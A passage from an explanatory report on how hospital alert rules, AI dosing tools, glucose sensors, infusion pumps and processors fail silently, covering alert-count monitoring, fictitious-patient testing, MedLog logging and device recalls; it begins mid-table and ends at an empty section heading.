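| The record software had a defect | 10 | An import tool scrambles diagnosis codes |
| Staff moved the rule between systems | 7 | The rule reaches the live system without its drug list |
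| The possible values changed | 6 | Stored weights switch from pounds to kilograms |
| Other causes | 10 | An outside service fails, or nobody switches a seasonal alert back on |

Of the 68 cases, 33 involved alerts that fired when they should not have, and 18 involved alerts that failed to fire when they should have. Users discovered 37 of the 68. Since users mostly notice false alerts, missing alerts probably make up a larger share of failures than 18 in 68. Testing found only five of the cases, but the collection understates how useful testing is because the researchers generally left out faults that testers had caught before a rule went live.

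One of the missing alerts involved carbamazepine, an epilepsy medicine whose level in the blood doctors need to monitor. The alert's rule listed codes for the drug's brands. When a new brand, Equetro, came on the market, the hospital added it to the ordering system but not to the rule, so doctors whose patients took Equetro received no reminder. An analyst found the fault without looking at the alert, by noticing a sudden dip in prescriptions for an older brand and working out that doctors had switched to one missing from the rule.

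Listing drugs by ingredient instead of by brand would have prevented this, since every new brand of carbamazepine would have been added automatically. But that method can fail when products with the same ingredient are taken in different ways. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases where a rule mishandled the way a patient takes a medicine. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, but in 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. One organisation's software automatically added the spray to its list of stop-smoking treatments. Smokers who used the spray then appeared to be receiving treatment, so their doctors no longer saw a suggestion to offer any. One of the researchers discovered the error after happening to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

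A similar fault at several organisations involved timolol eye drops, a beta blocker used to treat glaucoma. Many heart patients need a beta blocker in tablet form, but the alerts suggesting one did not appear for patients using the drops, because the rules counted the drops as beta blocker treatment. In another case, a hospital had switched off duplicate warnings for drugs given by different routes. This makes sense for a medicated shampoo and a tablet with the same ingredient, but it also removed the warning for a patient receiving both an injected and an oral blood thinner, which can cause serious bleeding.

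The other six cases involved unwanted alerts or wrongly selected patients. Users' comments exposed three of them. In one, a reminder to measure blood levels of cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, appeared for patients who used it only in their eyes, and a user wrote, "Cyclosporine is eye drops!" Wright and colleagues recommend searching for drug lists that mix forms that reach the bloodstream with forms that do not, since these lists are often wrong. They also suggest automatically notifying staff when an existing drug becomes available by a new route.

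### Counting alerts

A hospital can find some of these faults without waiting for complaints by monitoring its logs, much as a factory monitors the number of defective parts. The basic method has five steps:

1. Count how often each alert fires per day, week or month.
2. Choose a period when the alert was working properly and calculate its average count. This is the baseline.
3. Set limits above and below the baseline, usually three standard deviations away, so that ordinary variation rarely crosses them.
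4. Compare each new count with the limits.
5. Investigate any count outside them by checking what else changed at the time, such as a drug code, a software version or the opening of a clinic.

The choice between daily and monthly counts matters a great deal. Suppose an alert fires an average of 40 times a day, then starts to fade like the amiodarone reminder, with the average falling by 2% each month. If the firings are independent, the standard deviation of a count is about the square root of its average. After *t* months the expected daily count is 40 × 0.98ᵗ. It crosses the limit, three standard deviations below the original average, when it falls below 40 − 3√40, or about 21.

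| | Daily count | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 40 | 1,200 |
| **Standard deviation** | 6.3 | 34.6 |
| **Lower limit** | 21 | 1,096 |
| **Fall needed to cross it** | 47% | 9% |
| **Time until the expected count crosses it** | About 32 months | About 5 months |
| **Firings missed by then** | About 10,400 | About 350 |

Both columns use the same log entries, but adding up a month's firings smooths out random daily variation, so a much smaller decline becomes visible. Some days will fall below 21 earlier by chance, about one a month after the first year, but an analyst could easily dismiss one quiet day.

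A sudden stop is far easier to detect. If the alert goes from 40 firings a day to none, the first day's count is far below the limit, but someone who checks only monthly totals might not notice for weeks. Hospitals therefore need to check both daily counts and monthly totals. In one of the cases from 2018, a hospital's record system stopped receiving advice from an outside service that judges whether a scan is appropriate. The alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to zero for four days. No doctor complained, but automated monitoring detected the drop.

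The baseline also has to stay fixed. If the hospital compares each month only with the month before, the fading alert never falls by more than about 2%, so it never crosses a limit of 9%. It could lose half its firings in three years and still pass every monthly check. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated when a hospital grows or opens a new clinic, so someone has to decide each time whether a change is legitimate.

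For a baseline of *m* firings, the expected count crosses the lower limit only if it falls by more than 3/√*m* of the baseline. If the baseline is nine or fewer, the limit is zero or below and even a complete stop cannot cross it, so staff have to count rare alerts over longer periods. If a fault affects only a small part of what an alert covers, the total barely changes. A missing brand that accounts for 1% of 1,200 monthly reminders removes only 12, and the limit allows a fall of 104. The VA's identifier fault would probably have been difficult to see in a count too, because its missing warnings were scattered among other interaction warnings. Counting firings separately for each drug helps, although each count is then smaller and varies proportionally more.

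Real alerts also vary more than those in this example. They fire less often at weekends, and alerts about flu vaccination disappear every summer. Wider limits would prevent false alarms from these patterns but would also delay the discovery of a real fault.

### What happened when a hospital looked

*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of alert firings from 226 fixed rules at Oregon Health & Science University, which used software from Epic, one of the largest suppliers of hospital records. The data covered 8,300 alert-months, each being one month in which one alert was active. An expert looked at the graph for every rule and picked out 21 that seemed odd. Investigation showed that four were malfunctions and eight had innocent explanations, while nine remained unexplained.

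Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four before. Two directly concerned the safe use of high-risk medicines. The first alert made sure that doctors ordering enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, used a standard form that named who was managing the treatment. Analysts had created a dummy entry for enoxaparin in the drug list, and choosing it triggered the alert. During routine maintenance, the pharmacy added the real entry to the list. Doctors began choosing that one, and the alert went from firing about 60 to 100 times a month to fewer than ten. It never stopped completely because a few doctors had saved the dummy entry in their favourites.

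The second alert asked staff in a blood cancer clinic to record a patient's height, which many chemotherapy dose calculations require. The rule applied to one department in the software, which existed mainly for scheduling and billing. When the hospital discontinued that department, the alert stopped completely. The third, a reminder to give flu vaccines before discharge, stayed off for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave both times. The fourth, about heart patients and antiplatelet drugs, fired twice as often after someone edited the rule, and nobody could work out why.

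Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months is about one a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. If all nine unexplained cases were also malfunctions, the rate would be nearly four a year. Kassakian and colleagues could not explain those nine because they were investigating events up to five years old, and the record system overwrote the earlier version of a rule whenever someone edited it. The supplier offered a setting that kept old versions, but the hospital had not been using it.

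The researchers also tested whether statistical limits could replace the expert. They added rules for suspicious patterns, such as eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. Only 154 of the 226 alerts had a stable enough history for this method. Among these, the method flagged 18 of the 19 alerts the expert had picked, along with 44 others. The reported precision of 29% measures agreement with the expert. Only three of the 62 flagged alerts were confirmed malfunctions, although nobody investigated the other 44. A hospital that adopts the method would probably spend most of its effort explaining harmless changes.

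More recent work has focused on alerts that annoy people. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt clinicians at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They ranked the alerts by how often users had dismissed them over six months and showed those dismissed most often to a panel of more than 30 experts. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all dismissals. One alert, which checks whether a patient with an infection is in the right kind of isolation, became much more frequent in April 2023. The investigators found no error in its logic, but the increase coincided with the end of the requirement that everyone wear masks.

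That example shows that a jump in a graph is not always a software fault. However, the method is poorly suited to finding silent failures, because an alert that has stopped firing produces no dismissals and so falls to the bottom of the ranking or drops out of it. The screening also excluded warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A hospital could use this approach to greatly reduce unnecessary interruptions and still not notice that an amiodarone reminder was missing.

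### Rules that never worked

In 37 of the 68 cases from 2018, the alert was faulty from the day it went live. Counting how often such an alert fires is little help, since there is no healthy period to use as a baseline. Suppose a new rule should flag 50 patients a day but flags only 30 because its kidney-function threshold is wrong. The hospital will treat a count of around 30 as normal. If someone later corrects the threshold, the jump to 50 may be the first change on the graph that looks suspicious.

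To find this kind of fault, someone has to compare the alert with what it should do. The simplest way is to create fictitious patients, enter orders for them in the live system and check what appears. For the amiodarone reminder, a hospital might use three:

- a patient who has taken the drug for 13 months without a thyroid test, who should trigger the reminder
- a patient who has taken it for 11 months, who should not
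- a patient who has taken it for 13 months and had a thyroid test last month, who should not

A fictitious patient created before November 2009 would have kept the old drug code and passed the test every year. The tester therefore has to enter a new amiodarone order after each change, with a start date in the past to avoid waiting a year for the result.

Wright and colleagues recommended testing both existing and new rules in the live system after every change to decision support and every major upgrade, with the testing done by an analyst who had not built the rule. Kassakian and colleagues doubted that this could cover everything. In the enoxaparin case, the pharmacy had updated a drug list, but nobody had changed the rule itself. Hospitals make such updates so often that retesting every alert by hand each time would probably be impossible. Automation answers much of this objection. A computer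 could run 600 tests overnight, enough for three on each of 200 alerts, although staff would still need to write the tests and update the expected answers when guidelines change. Some hospitals also forbid testing in the live system, where rules can fail even if they work perfectly in a test system.

### How hospitals score

The Leapfrog Group, an organisation that grades hospitals on safety, uses fictitious patients to test medication warnings in American hospitals. It gives each hospital 10 to 14 of these patients and a set of medication orders, many of them dangerous. Doctors or other prescribers enter the orders in the hospital's live system and write down any warning they see. The score is the share of test orders that produce the correct warning. Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024, according to Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication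 knowledge base product as designed*.

One study compared Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, with every alert switched on to the same database as installed in hospitals. The full database scored 94%, while hospitals using it in 2018 averaged 65.7%, ranging from 24% to 100%. The hospitals' systems warned about 78% of dangerous drug interactions but only 36% of drugs that were unsafe for a patient's medical condition. For orders that could kill a patient, the average was 81%, and some hospitals had no working warnings. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and the results favor the product. But the wide range between hospitals with the same database is hard to explain except by how each hospital set it up.

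That range has persisted. In the 2024 test, one group of 16 hospitals with the same record software and drug database scored from 26% to 89%. A patient could be much safer in one of these hospitals than in another without the patient or most of the staff knowing it.

Hospitals deliberately switch off many alerts to avoid overwhelming doctors, so this test can't show whether a missing alert was switched off on purpose or has a broken rule. To find out, a hospital has to compare its results with a list of the alerts it meant to have and investigate every listed alert that did not appear.

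Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* reports that 90% of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard for computerised ordering in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. However, Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) sets the pass mark at warnings for 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, so a hospital can pass even if its system misses four in ten. An alert can also break after the hospital passes. The yearly test is valuable for finding rules that never worked, but it cannot replace the hospital's own tests after each change.

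Co and colleagues argue that hospitals should test AI tools for ordering medicines in a similar way, at least once a year. One test per situation is enough for a fixed rule, but a large language model may give a safe answer nine times and a dangerous one the tenth, so testers would have to run each case many times and record how often the model fails.

### What an AI log needs to contain

A hospital can count a learned model's outputs much as it counts alerts. *State of the AI* describes a team that monitors its organisation's own radiology models with daily checks for technical failures and weekly checks for trends, using control limits based on earlier counts. These checks can show that a model has stopped running or that its use has changed. The hospital needs a much fuller record to find out why a model gave a particular patient a wrong answer.

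Suppose an AI assistant recommends a full dose of an antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys, and the doctor accepts it. The mistake could have started in several places, and an investigator would need different information to check each one.

| What the log holds | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including the full prompt and the date of each test result | Whether the kidney result reached the model, and how old it was |
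| Model version and settings | Whether the errors began with an update |
| Sources the model retrieved | Whether it used an outdated dosing guideline |
| Output exactly as displayed | Whether the model gave the wrong dose or other software altered it |
| User's identity and action | Who saw the advice, and whether they accepted, changed or ignored it |
| Patient, time and record number | Which other patients received similar advice |
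| Outcome | Whether the patient received the dose and came to harm |

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard called MedLog that covers all of this. MedLog creates one record each time a model runs, with nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The artifacts field holds retrieved documents and any reasoning the model writes down. It is optional, to save space, but it is essential for an assistant that looks up doses. Without it, an investigator could not tell whether the model misread a correct guideline or followed a wrong one.

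Rerunning a model on saved inputs is an unreliable way to recover its original answer, so keeping only the inputs saves even more space but risks losing that answer. In one of the four MedLog trials, at the University of California San Diego, a language model answered questions about the care of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the researchers compared its answers when it ran more than once on the same question. On average, 95.4% of pairs of answers agreed. But when the question was whether a note showed that the patient had already left the hospital, the model contradicted itself at least once for 36.6% of patients. A rerun might therefore give the right answer to a question the model had originally got wrong.

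The trial in Bern, Switzerland, revealed a silent failure in BEACON, a machine-learning model that estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of circulatory failure, partly from blood tests for lactate. Noori and colleagues looked at records from patients whose circulation did fail within the next eight hours. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, and the model had apparently learned to lower its risk estimate when there was no recent test. A doctor who saw the score fall could easily have thought that the patient was improving.

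BEACON's developers had anticipated this problem and tested for it, but they found only a small effect because their test excluded times when recent measurements were missing. Nobody at the bedside noticed the problem either. The researchers found it because the log linked each score to the age of the blood test behind it and to what happened to the patient afterwards. A log that includes outcomes partly solves the problem of rules that never worked. It can reveal that a model has been wrong since its first day, without the comparison to a period when the system worked that a count of alarms requires.

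Such a detailed log is expensive to keep and contains sensitive information about patients and staff. BEACON recalculated its risks every five minutes, which produced 223,840 records for 212 patients. MedLog can reduce the burden by storing a pointer to a test result instead of a copy, or by saving full details for only a sample of cases. Both methods could undermine a later investigation. A pointer is useful only if the database preserves the value the model received. If a later correction overwrites that value, as happened with the rules in Oregon, the evidence is lost. A 1% random sample can give a good estimate of how often a model makes a common error, but if 1,000 patients received a wrong dose, it would contain full details for only about 10 of them, far too few for a look-back review.

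Even a complete log omits patients for whom the model never ran. MedLog opens a record as soon as a model starts, so a run that crashes is still logged. But if a faulty code keeps a patient from reaching the model, the log has no record of that patient. A hospital can find these patients only by comparing the log with a separate list of everyone the model should have assessed. For the amiodarone reminder, the pharmacy's list of patients who had collected the drug would have been enough for this comparison.

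## What happens when a sensor, pump or processor is at fault?

Even a complete log contains only the data that reached the software. If a glucose sensor sends a reading that is too low, the log will show that reading and a dose that fits it, and an investigator will see nothing wrong. When a pump fails, the order, the record and the settings on the screen may all be correct while the patient receives less of the drug than ordered. The sensor and pump faults described here arose in physical parts or in the devices' conventional software, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, attributes none of them to a learned model.

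### A glucose sensor that read too low

People who take insulin need to know their blood sugar to choose a dose. Many wear a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor that measures glucose in the fluid under the skin and sends the result to a phone or handheld reader. In November 2025, the manufacturer Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings below the true level. The cause was a manufacturing problem that could let carbon build up in the sensor (*FDA recall Z-1021-2026*). Abbott (2025) traced the problem to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors in the US had come from that line.

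FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 7 January 2026. "Associated" means that Abbott had received reports linking these injuries to the sensors, not that a false reading was shown to have caused each one. The 860 injuries also can't be divided by the 3 million sensors to give a rate, because those sensors were all in the US. Abbott's earlier count, from November 2025, was 736 severe events worldwide, with only 57 of them and none of the deaths in the US.

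The number of people exposed to the fault must also be well below 3 million, because about half of the sensors had already expired or been used, each person replaces a sensor roughly every two weeks, and only some sensors from the faulty line read low. Neither the company nor the regulator says how many people took a wrong dose.

A false reading becomes a wrong dose through simple arithmetic. To bring down high blood sugar, many people calculate a correction dose:

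units of insulin = (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor

The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose. Someone with a target of 110 mg/dL and a correction factor of 40 needs four units when their glucose is 270. If the sensor wrongly shows 120, the formula gives a quarter of a unit, and they will probably take nothing. If it shows 65, the phone sounds a low-glucose alarm and they eat something sugary, which pushes their real level even higher. In both cases, the high-glucose alarm they needed doesn't sound.

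One missed correction dose usually does little damage. FDA's warning concerns falsely low readings over an extended period, during which someone may skip or delay several doses. Without enough insulin, the body breaks down fat for energy and produces acids called ketones, which can build up to a life-threatening level. Falsely high readings can be dangerous much sooner, because they can lead someone to inject insulin they do not need and lose consciousness within hours. An earlier recall of Libre 3 sensors, FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall*, concerned falsely high readings.

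### When an algorithm adjusts the insulin

In the example above, a person saw the number and chose the dose. An automated insulin delivery system makes most of those decisions itself. Every few minutes, a controller takes the latest sensor reading, predicts future glucose levels and adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. The user usually still tells the system about meals, but nobody approves the changes to the background dose. If the reading is falsely low, the controller reduces or stops the insulin, as it was designed to do.

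The screen can then show better glucose control than the user actually has. Suppose the sensor always reads 80 mg/dL too low and the controller aims for 110. The controller will adjust the insulin until the sensor reads about 110, when the true level is about 190. The graph will show near-perfect control, and the better the controller is at reaching its target, the more convincing the graph will look. Real systems limit how far they can change a dose, and a real sensor's error varies, so the numbers would not match this example exactly, but the user would still see a reassuring reading while receiving too little insulin.

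If the pump's history shows that someone who normally needs 40 units of insulin a day suddenly seems to need 25, without a change in diet or exercise, the sensor may be wrong. People who inject by hand may notice that they are taking less, but with automated delivery, the software would have to alert the user. FDA's injury count does not separate people using automated systems from those choosing their own doses, so it cannot show which group the fault harmed more.

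### Why a fingerstick is an independent check

A fingerstick test uses a fresh drop of blood, a disposable strip and a meter. It uses none of the sensor's data, so carbon inside the sensor cannot change the result. Small differences between the sensor and the meter are normal because glucose in the fluid under the skin lags several minutes behind glucose in the blood. The difference between 120 on the phone and 270 on the meter is much too large for this lag to explain. The meter can also be wrong, for example if there is sugar on the finger, so a surprising result is worth repeating after washing.

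Abbott advised people to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor's readings did not match their symptoms or expectations. This advice only helps if the user suspects a problem, and users can easily attribute thirst and tiredness to a hot day or a bad night. FDA notes that the Libre 3 systems are intended to replace blood glucose testing for treatment decisions, and people who bought the sensor to avoid fingersticks will not do many. A routine fingerstick with each new sensor would catch one that was wrong from the start, but it could miss one that became inaccurate a few days later.

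Users caught some of the faulty sensors. Abbott told customers in its letter, *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*, that it learned of the problem through product monitoring, after users reported incorrect low readings. In its public announcement, the company attributed the discovery to internal testing. Both accounts can be true if the reports prompted the tests.

In August 2026, the FDA authorised the Libre Duo, the first wearable device to monitor both glucose and ketones continuously (FDA, 2026). Rising ketones alongside an apparently normal glucose level could reveal that someone lacks insulin. But one manufacturing fault might distort both measurements because they come from the same device, so a fingerstick would be a stronger check on the sensor.

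### Dose limits in hospital pumps

Hospital infusion pumps have a different safeguard, the drug library. Pharmacists enter the hospital's medicines, their concentrations and the permitted doses into an editing program, then send the library to the pumps. When a nurse selects a drug and programs a dose, the pump compares the dose with the limits for that drug. If the dose is outside a soft limit, the pump gives a warning that the nurse can override, but if it is outside a hard limit, the pump blocks the dose until the nurse changes it.

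A hospital might set a soft upper limit of 5 mg and a hard limit of 10 mg for a bolus of morphine, a single dose given over a short time. If a nurse who wants to give 4 mg types 40, the dose exceeds the hard limit and is blocked. If the nurse types 8, the dose exceeds only the soft limit, which the nurse must be able to override because 8 mg may be right for a patient who is used to opioids.

In April 2026, the manufacturer ICU Medical warned that its Plum pumps might not show this alert. According to Health Canada's *Plum Solo and Plum Duo Precision IV Pumps*, the fault occurred when the drug's rules included both a maximum dose and soft limits for a bolus, and the nurse programmed a bolus outside a soft limit. The pump then let the nurse confirm and start the dose without a pop-up warning. The icon for a soft-limit override was also missing from the confirmation screen and appeared on the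 delivery screen only after the bolus had started. Hard limits still worked. In the morphine example, the pump would have allowed doses between 5 and 10 mg without a warning but would still have blocked 40 mg.

FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) classifies the cause as a software design change and counts 13,613 pumps. Until ICU Medical could supply an update, clinicians were to look for the override icon beside the box where they entered the bolus dose. A small icon is a weaker safeguard than a pop-up that interrupts the nurse. The fault affected only hospitals that had set both kinds of limit, so a hospital with a more thorough drug library could be more exposed than one that had left out the maximum dose.

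A year earlier, a different fault had affected the maximum dose, which caps doses that the pump calculates from a patient's weight or body surface area. For a drug given at 15 mg per kilogram with a maximum of 1,000 mg, a 60 kg patient would get 900 mg. If the nurse corrects the weight to 90 kg, the calculation gives 1,350 mg and the pump should warn that this is over the maximum. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ICU Medical Plum* (2025) reports that one sequence of steps on the Plum Duo could bypass that warning. The record covers 1,701 pumps. ICU Medical told users to clear the whole program before changing a weight or body surface area, which suggests that the pump did not recheck the limit after such a change. The FDA record lists the cause as still under investigation, but the fault arose in the pump's software workflow.

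ICU Medical found both faults through internal testing, but only after hospitals had the pumps. The VA's identifier fault, by contrast, came to light through a lucky false warning. A tester who deliberately enters an excessive dose expects an alert, unlike a nurse who enters one by mistake.

FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall LifeShield Infusion Safety Software Suite* (2025) describes another fault, in ICU Medical's library editor. The editor gives pharmacists a summary of changes to review before they approve a new version of the library. After some hospitals moved to a newer release of the editor, the summary stopped working properly for the libraries they had transferred. The fault involved only seven customers, but all of a hospital's pumps of that type share the same library. If a hard limit of 10 mg became 100 mg and the pharmacist approved it, every one of those pumps would accept a tenfold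 overdose. The pharmacists could still check the version history or export a full report.

A physical mistake in a dispensing robot could spread in a similar way. If a technician fills a canister with the wrong tablets, the robot packs them in pouches that carry the intended drug's name and barcode. The nurse's scanner then reports a match because it reads only the pouch's barcode. Scanning the manufacturer's bottle when refilling the canister could catch the mistake before any patient receives a pouch.

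### Pumps that seemed to infuse

Dose limits apply to what the nurse programs and do not confirm that the medicine reaches the patient. Baxter's Spectrum pumps could appear to be running normally while delivering little or nothing, because of how they responded to a blockage between the fluid bag and the pump.

FDA's *Baxter Healthcare Recalls SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pumps with Master Drug Library* explains how the warning disappeared:

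1. A closed clamp or kinked tube blocks the flow, and the pump sounds an alarm.
2. The nurse acknowledges the alarm and restarts the infusion, but the tube is still partly or fully blocked.
3. The pump has now adjusted its blockage detection, and the new setting applies until the infusion ends.
4. The pump may not sound the alarm again, even though the patient is receiving less than the programmed dose.

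The pump failed to sound an alarm for the physical blockage because of how Baxter had designed it to detect blockages. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Baxter SIGMA Spectrum* (2022) gives the cause as device design. Baxter told nurses to inspect the tubing before restarting the pump and then check that drops were falling in the drip chamber, the small clear tube below the bag. Falling drops show that fluid is leaving the bag, whatever the pump's screen displays, but they don't show the exact dose, so a nurse could miss a partial blockage that slows the flow.

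FDAnews' *FDA Provides Update on Baxter's Recall of Sigma Spectrum Infusion Pump* says the recall covers 277,450 products distributed since February 2015. Over five years, Baxter had received reports of 51 serious injuries and three deaths that might be related. These figures probably miss some cases. If a very sick patient's blood pressure falls while a pump appears to be delivering the drug that supports it, a doctor may reasonably conclude that the patient is getting worse and increase the dose.

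Baxter's software update to restore the missing alarm caused too many false alarms about blockages, which interrupted treatment. FDA's *Baxter Healthcare Corporation Recalls SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pumps with Master Drug Library* reports 131 complaints, three serious injuries and no deaths. In June 2023, Baxter began arranging to return the pumps to the previous software, which still had the original fault, while it worked on a fix for both problems. A more sensitive detector will generally catch more real blockages but also produce more false alarms, so a manufacturer that tests only for missed blockages can easily increase false alarms.

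The Tandem Mobi, a small wearable insulin pump, shows that false alarms can cause serious harm. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that certain pumps detected blockages that did not exist and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The pump sounded an alarm each time, but a sleeping user may not respond, and one who has cleared several false alarms may respond more slowly to the next. The injury total is higher than for the Libre sensors, but this doesn't show that the pump was riskier, because the number of people exposed to each fault is unknown.

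The fault in Baxter's newer Novum IQ pump appears to have been mainly physical. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, the pump could deliver too little drug after a nurse more than doubled the flow rate. The shortfall was greater when the increase was larger or the pump had run longer at the lower rate. In the worst case, no drug flowed. By late June 2025, Baxter had reported 79 serious injuries and two deaths. It was also receiving more reports of wrong doses that might have come from incorrectly loaded tubing.

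Staff who could not safely change the pump and tubing were told to move the tubing along by about half an inch before a large rate increase, which suggests that the pump had flattened the section of tube inside it. In a separate notice about the same pump, FDA says that tubing left loaded while the pump is off or on standby can become compressed and deliver too little. This kind of fault is especially dangerous because nurses often increase a rate sharply when a patient is deteriorating. A pump's log is poor evidence of delivery because pumps of this type generally calculate the volume from the movement of their mechanism, so the log may show a full dose when the compressed tube has delivered less.

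| Fault | Cause | Warning lost | Check that does not rely on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Libre 3 sensors** | Physical: carbon build-up | High-glucose alarm | Fingerstick |
| **Plum pumps, 2026** | Software | Soft-limit alert for a bolus | Comparing the dose with a printed guideline |
| **Plum pumps, 2025** | Software workflow; full cause under investigation | Maximum-dose alert | Recalculating after a change of weight |
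| **Spectrum pumps** | Physical blockage, which the pump's design could miss | Repeat blockage alarm | Drops in the drip chamber |
| **Novum IQ pumps** | Apparently physical: compressed tubing | No specific alarm described | Fluid left in the bag |

### Processors that calculate incorrectly

The processors that run the software in all these devices can get a calculation wrong without reporting an error, so the program carries on with the wrong number. This is called silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta. A program calculated the size of each compressed file before opening it and skipped files whose size was zero. One core, a processing unit within a chip, calculated 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, although it correctly calculated 1.1 to the power 52 as 142. The program therefore skipped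 files that had contents, and they went missing from the database. The machine's logs recorded no fault, and several engineering teams had to work backwards from the missing files to find the core.

Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with such defects. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar problem at Google, with a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Engineers had previously worried mostly about random errors from radiation, which are unlikely to recur in the same calculation, but a manufacturing defect can produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. When Dixit and colleagues repeated their test three times on the faulty core, they got the same two errors each time.

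Later figures suggest these defects are still common. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres can silently produce wrong results. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer ones. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices. Among AI chips that Google already knew to be defective, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days.

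Hospital software also raises numbers to powers, for example in a common formula for kidney function that doctors use to choose doses of many drugs. A result of 0 would look absurd, but a pharmacist could easily believe a result of 48 when the right answer was 84. These findings come from data centres and include no medication errors, but they make it plausible that silent data corruption could cause one.

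Such errors would also be hard to connect to one another. If a dose-recommendation service spread its work evenly over 1,000 chips, and one chip got 1% of its recommendations wrong, that chip would handle 1,000 of every million recommendations and produce ten errors. The ten patients might have different drugs, doctors and hospitals. An investigator who reran a case would probably get the right answer, because the work would go to another chip. Investigators could find the link only if the log recorded which machine had produced each recommendation.

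Large technology companies have several ways to find faulty machines. On one type of Google server, tests before use caught 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually found, and later tests caught 29%. Analysis of suspicious events such as crashes found another 49%, and checks built into the software services found the last 10%. Meta also runs brief tests alongside ordinary work, covering all its machines within days. A hospital with a few dozen servers is unlikely to have such a programme, and would have too few machines to recognise a pattern even if it did.

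### Corrupted calculations in AI models

An AI model performs billions of calculations to produce an answer, so one error may make no difference. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested this by changing a single bit (a 0 or 1 in the computer's memory or calculations) while three small open language models answered questions from 13 sets of tasks. They repeated the test ten times for each question. Accuracy fell by up to about four percentage points on multiple-choice questions and five on tasks such as mathematics and programming, so most of the changes did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

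Timing also mattered on multiple-choice questions, where an error was most harmful while the model was producing the first piece of its answer and had almost no effect after that. A dose may be similarly vulnerable while the model is writing the number, since one digit can decide whether it is safe. Huang and colleagues caused an error in every test run, so the drop of four or five points measures the damage when a fault occurs, not how often patients would receive wrong answers. Real faults may also differ from those in the tests. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated defects in a data-centre graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, and found that single-bit changes made up a minority of the resulting errors. Some of the others produced infinite or undefined values, which software can detect more easily.

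Running a calculation on two different chips and comparing the results would expose most errors of this kind, but it would take roughly twice the computing. A dose calculation needs so little computing that doubling it would be trivial. Running the calculation twice on the same chip is much less useful, as Facebook's faulty core showed.

Comparing the outputs of two chips cannot detect an error that entered the model during training. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by the developers of Google's Gemini that silent corruption could affect training at Gemini's scale every one to two weeks. Some errors fade as training continues, while others distort later updates and leave lasting damage. A hospital that installed a damaged model would have the same systematic error on every chip, so two correctly working chips could agree on the same bad advice. To find the error, the hospital would have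 to test the model on cases where it already knew the right treatment.

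## What medication errors do AI models make?

Researchers have tested language models on thousands of questions about doses, interactions and prescriptions, and models that were current in mid-2026 still got many of them wrong. The tests measure only how often models give wrong answers, so their error rates are not rates of medication errors or of harm to patients. A similar mistake would harm a patient only if it came up in real care, someone acted on it, later checks missed it, and it was serious enough to do damage.

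### A heart drug and a rival's product

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that searches the medical literature and writes answers for clinicians. The company claims that almost two-thirds of American physicians actively use it, according to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the school found that its advice on medicines included a dangerously high dose for a heart drug. It also answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply. These examples show that the tool can make serious mistakes, but not how often. Bergsbaken recommends using such tools alongside other resources.

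In October 2026, the American company Doximity published a comparison of its dose-checking tool with general-purpose AI models. Hughes (2026) reports in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* that Doximity's tool did better. Landi (2026) reports in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* that more than 190 health systems have bought the company's AI software, and describes the dose checker as part of Doximity's effort to compete on reliability. Researchers with nothing to sell have also found that general-purpose models make dosing errors, so that claim is believable, but someone other than Doximity needs to test whether its tool makes fewer.

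### What independent tests found

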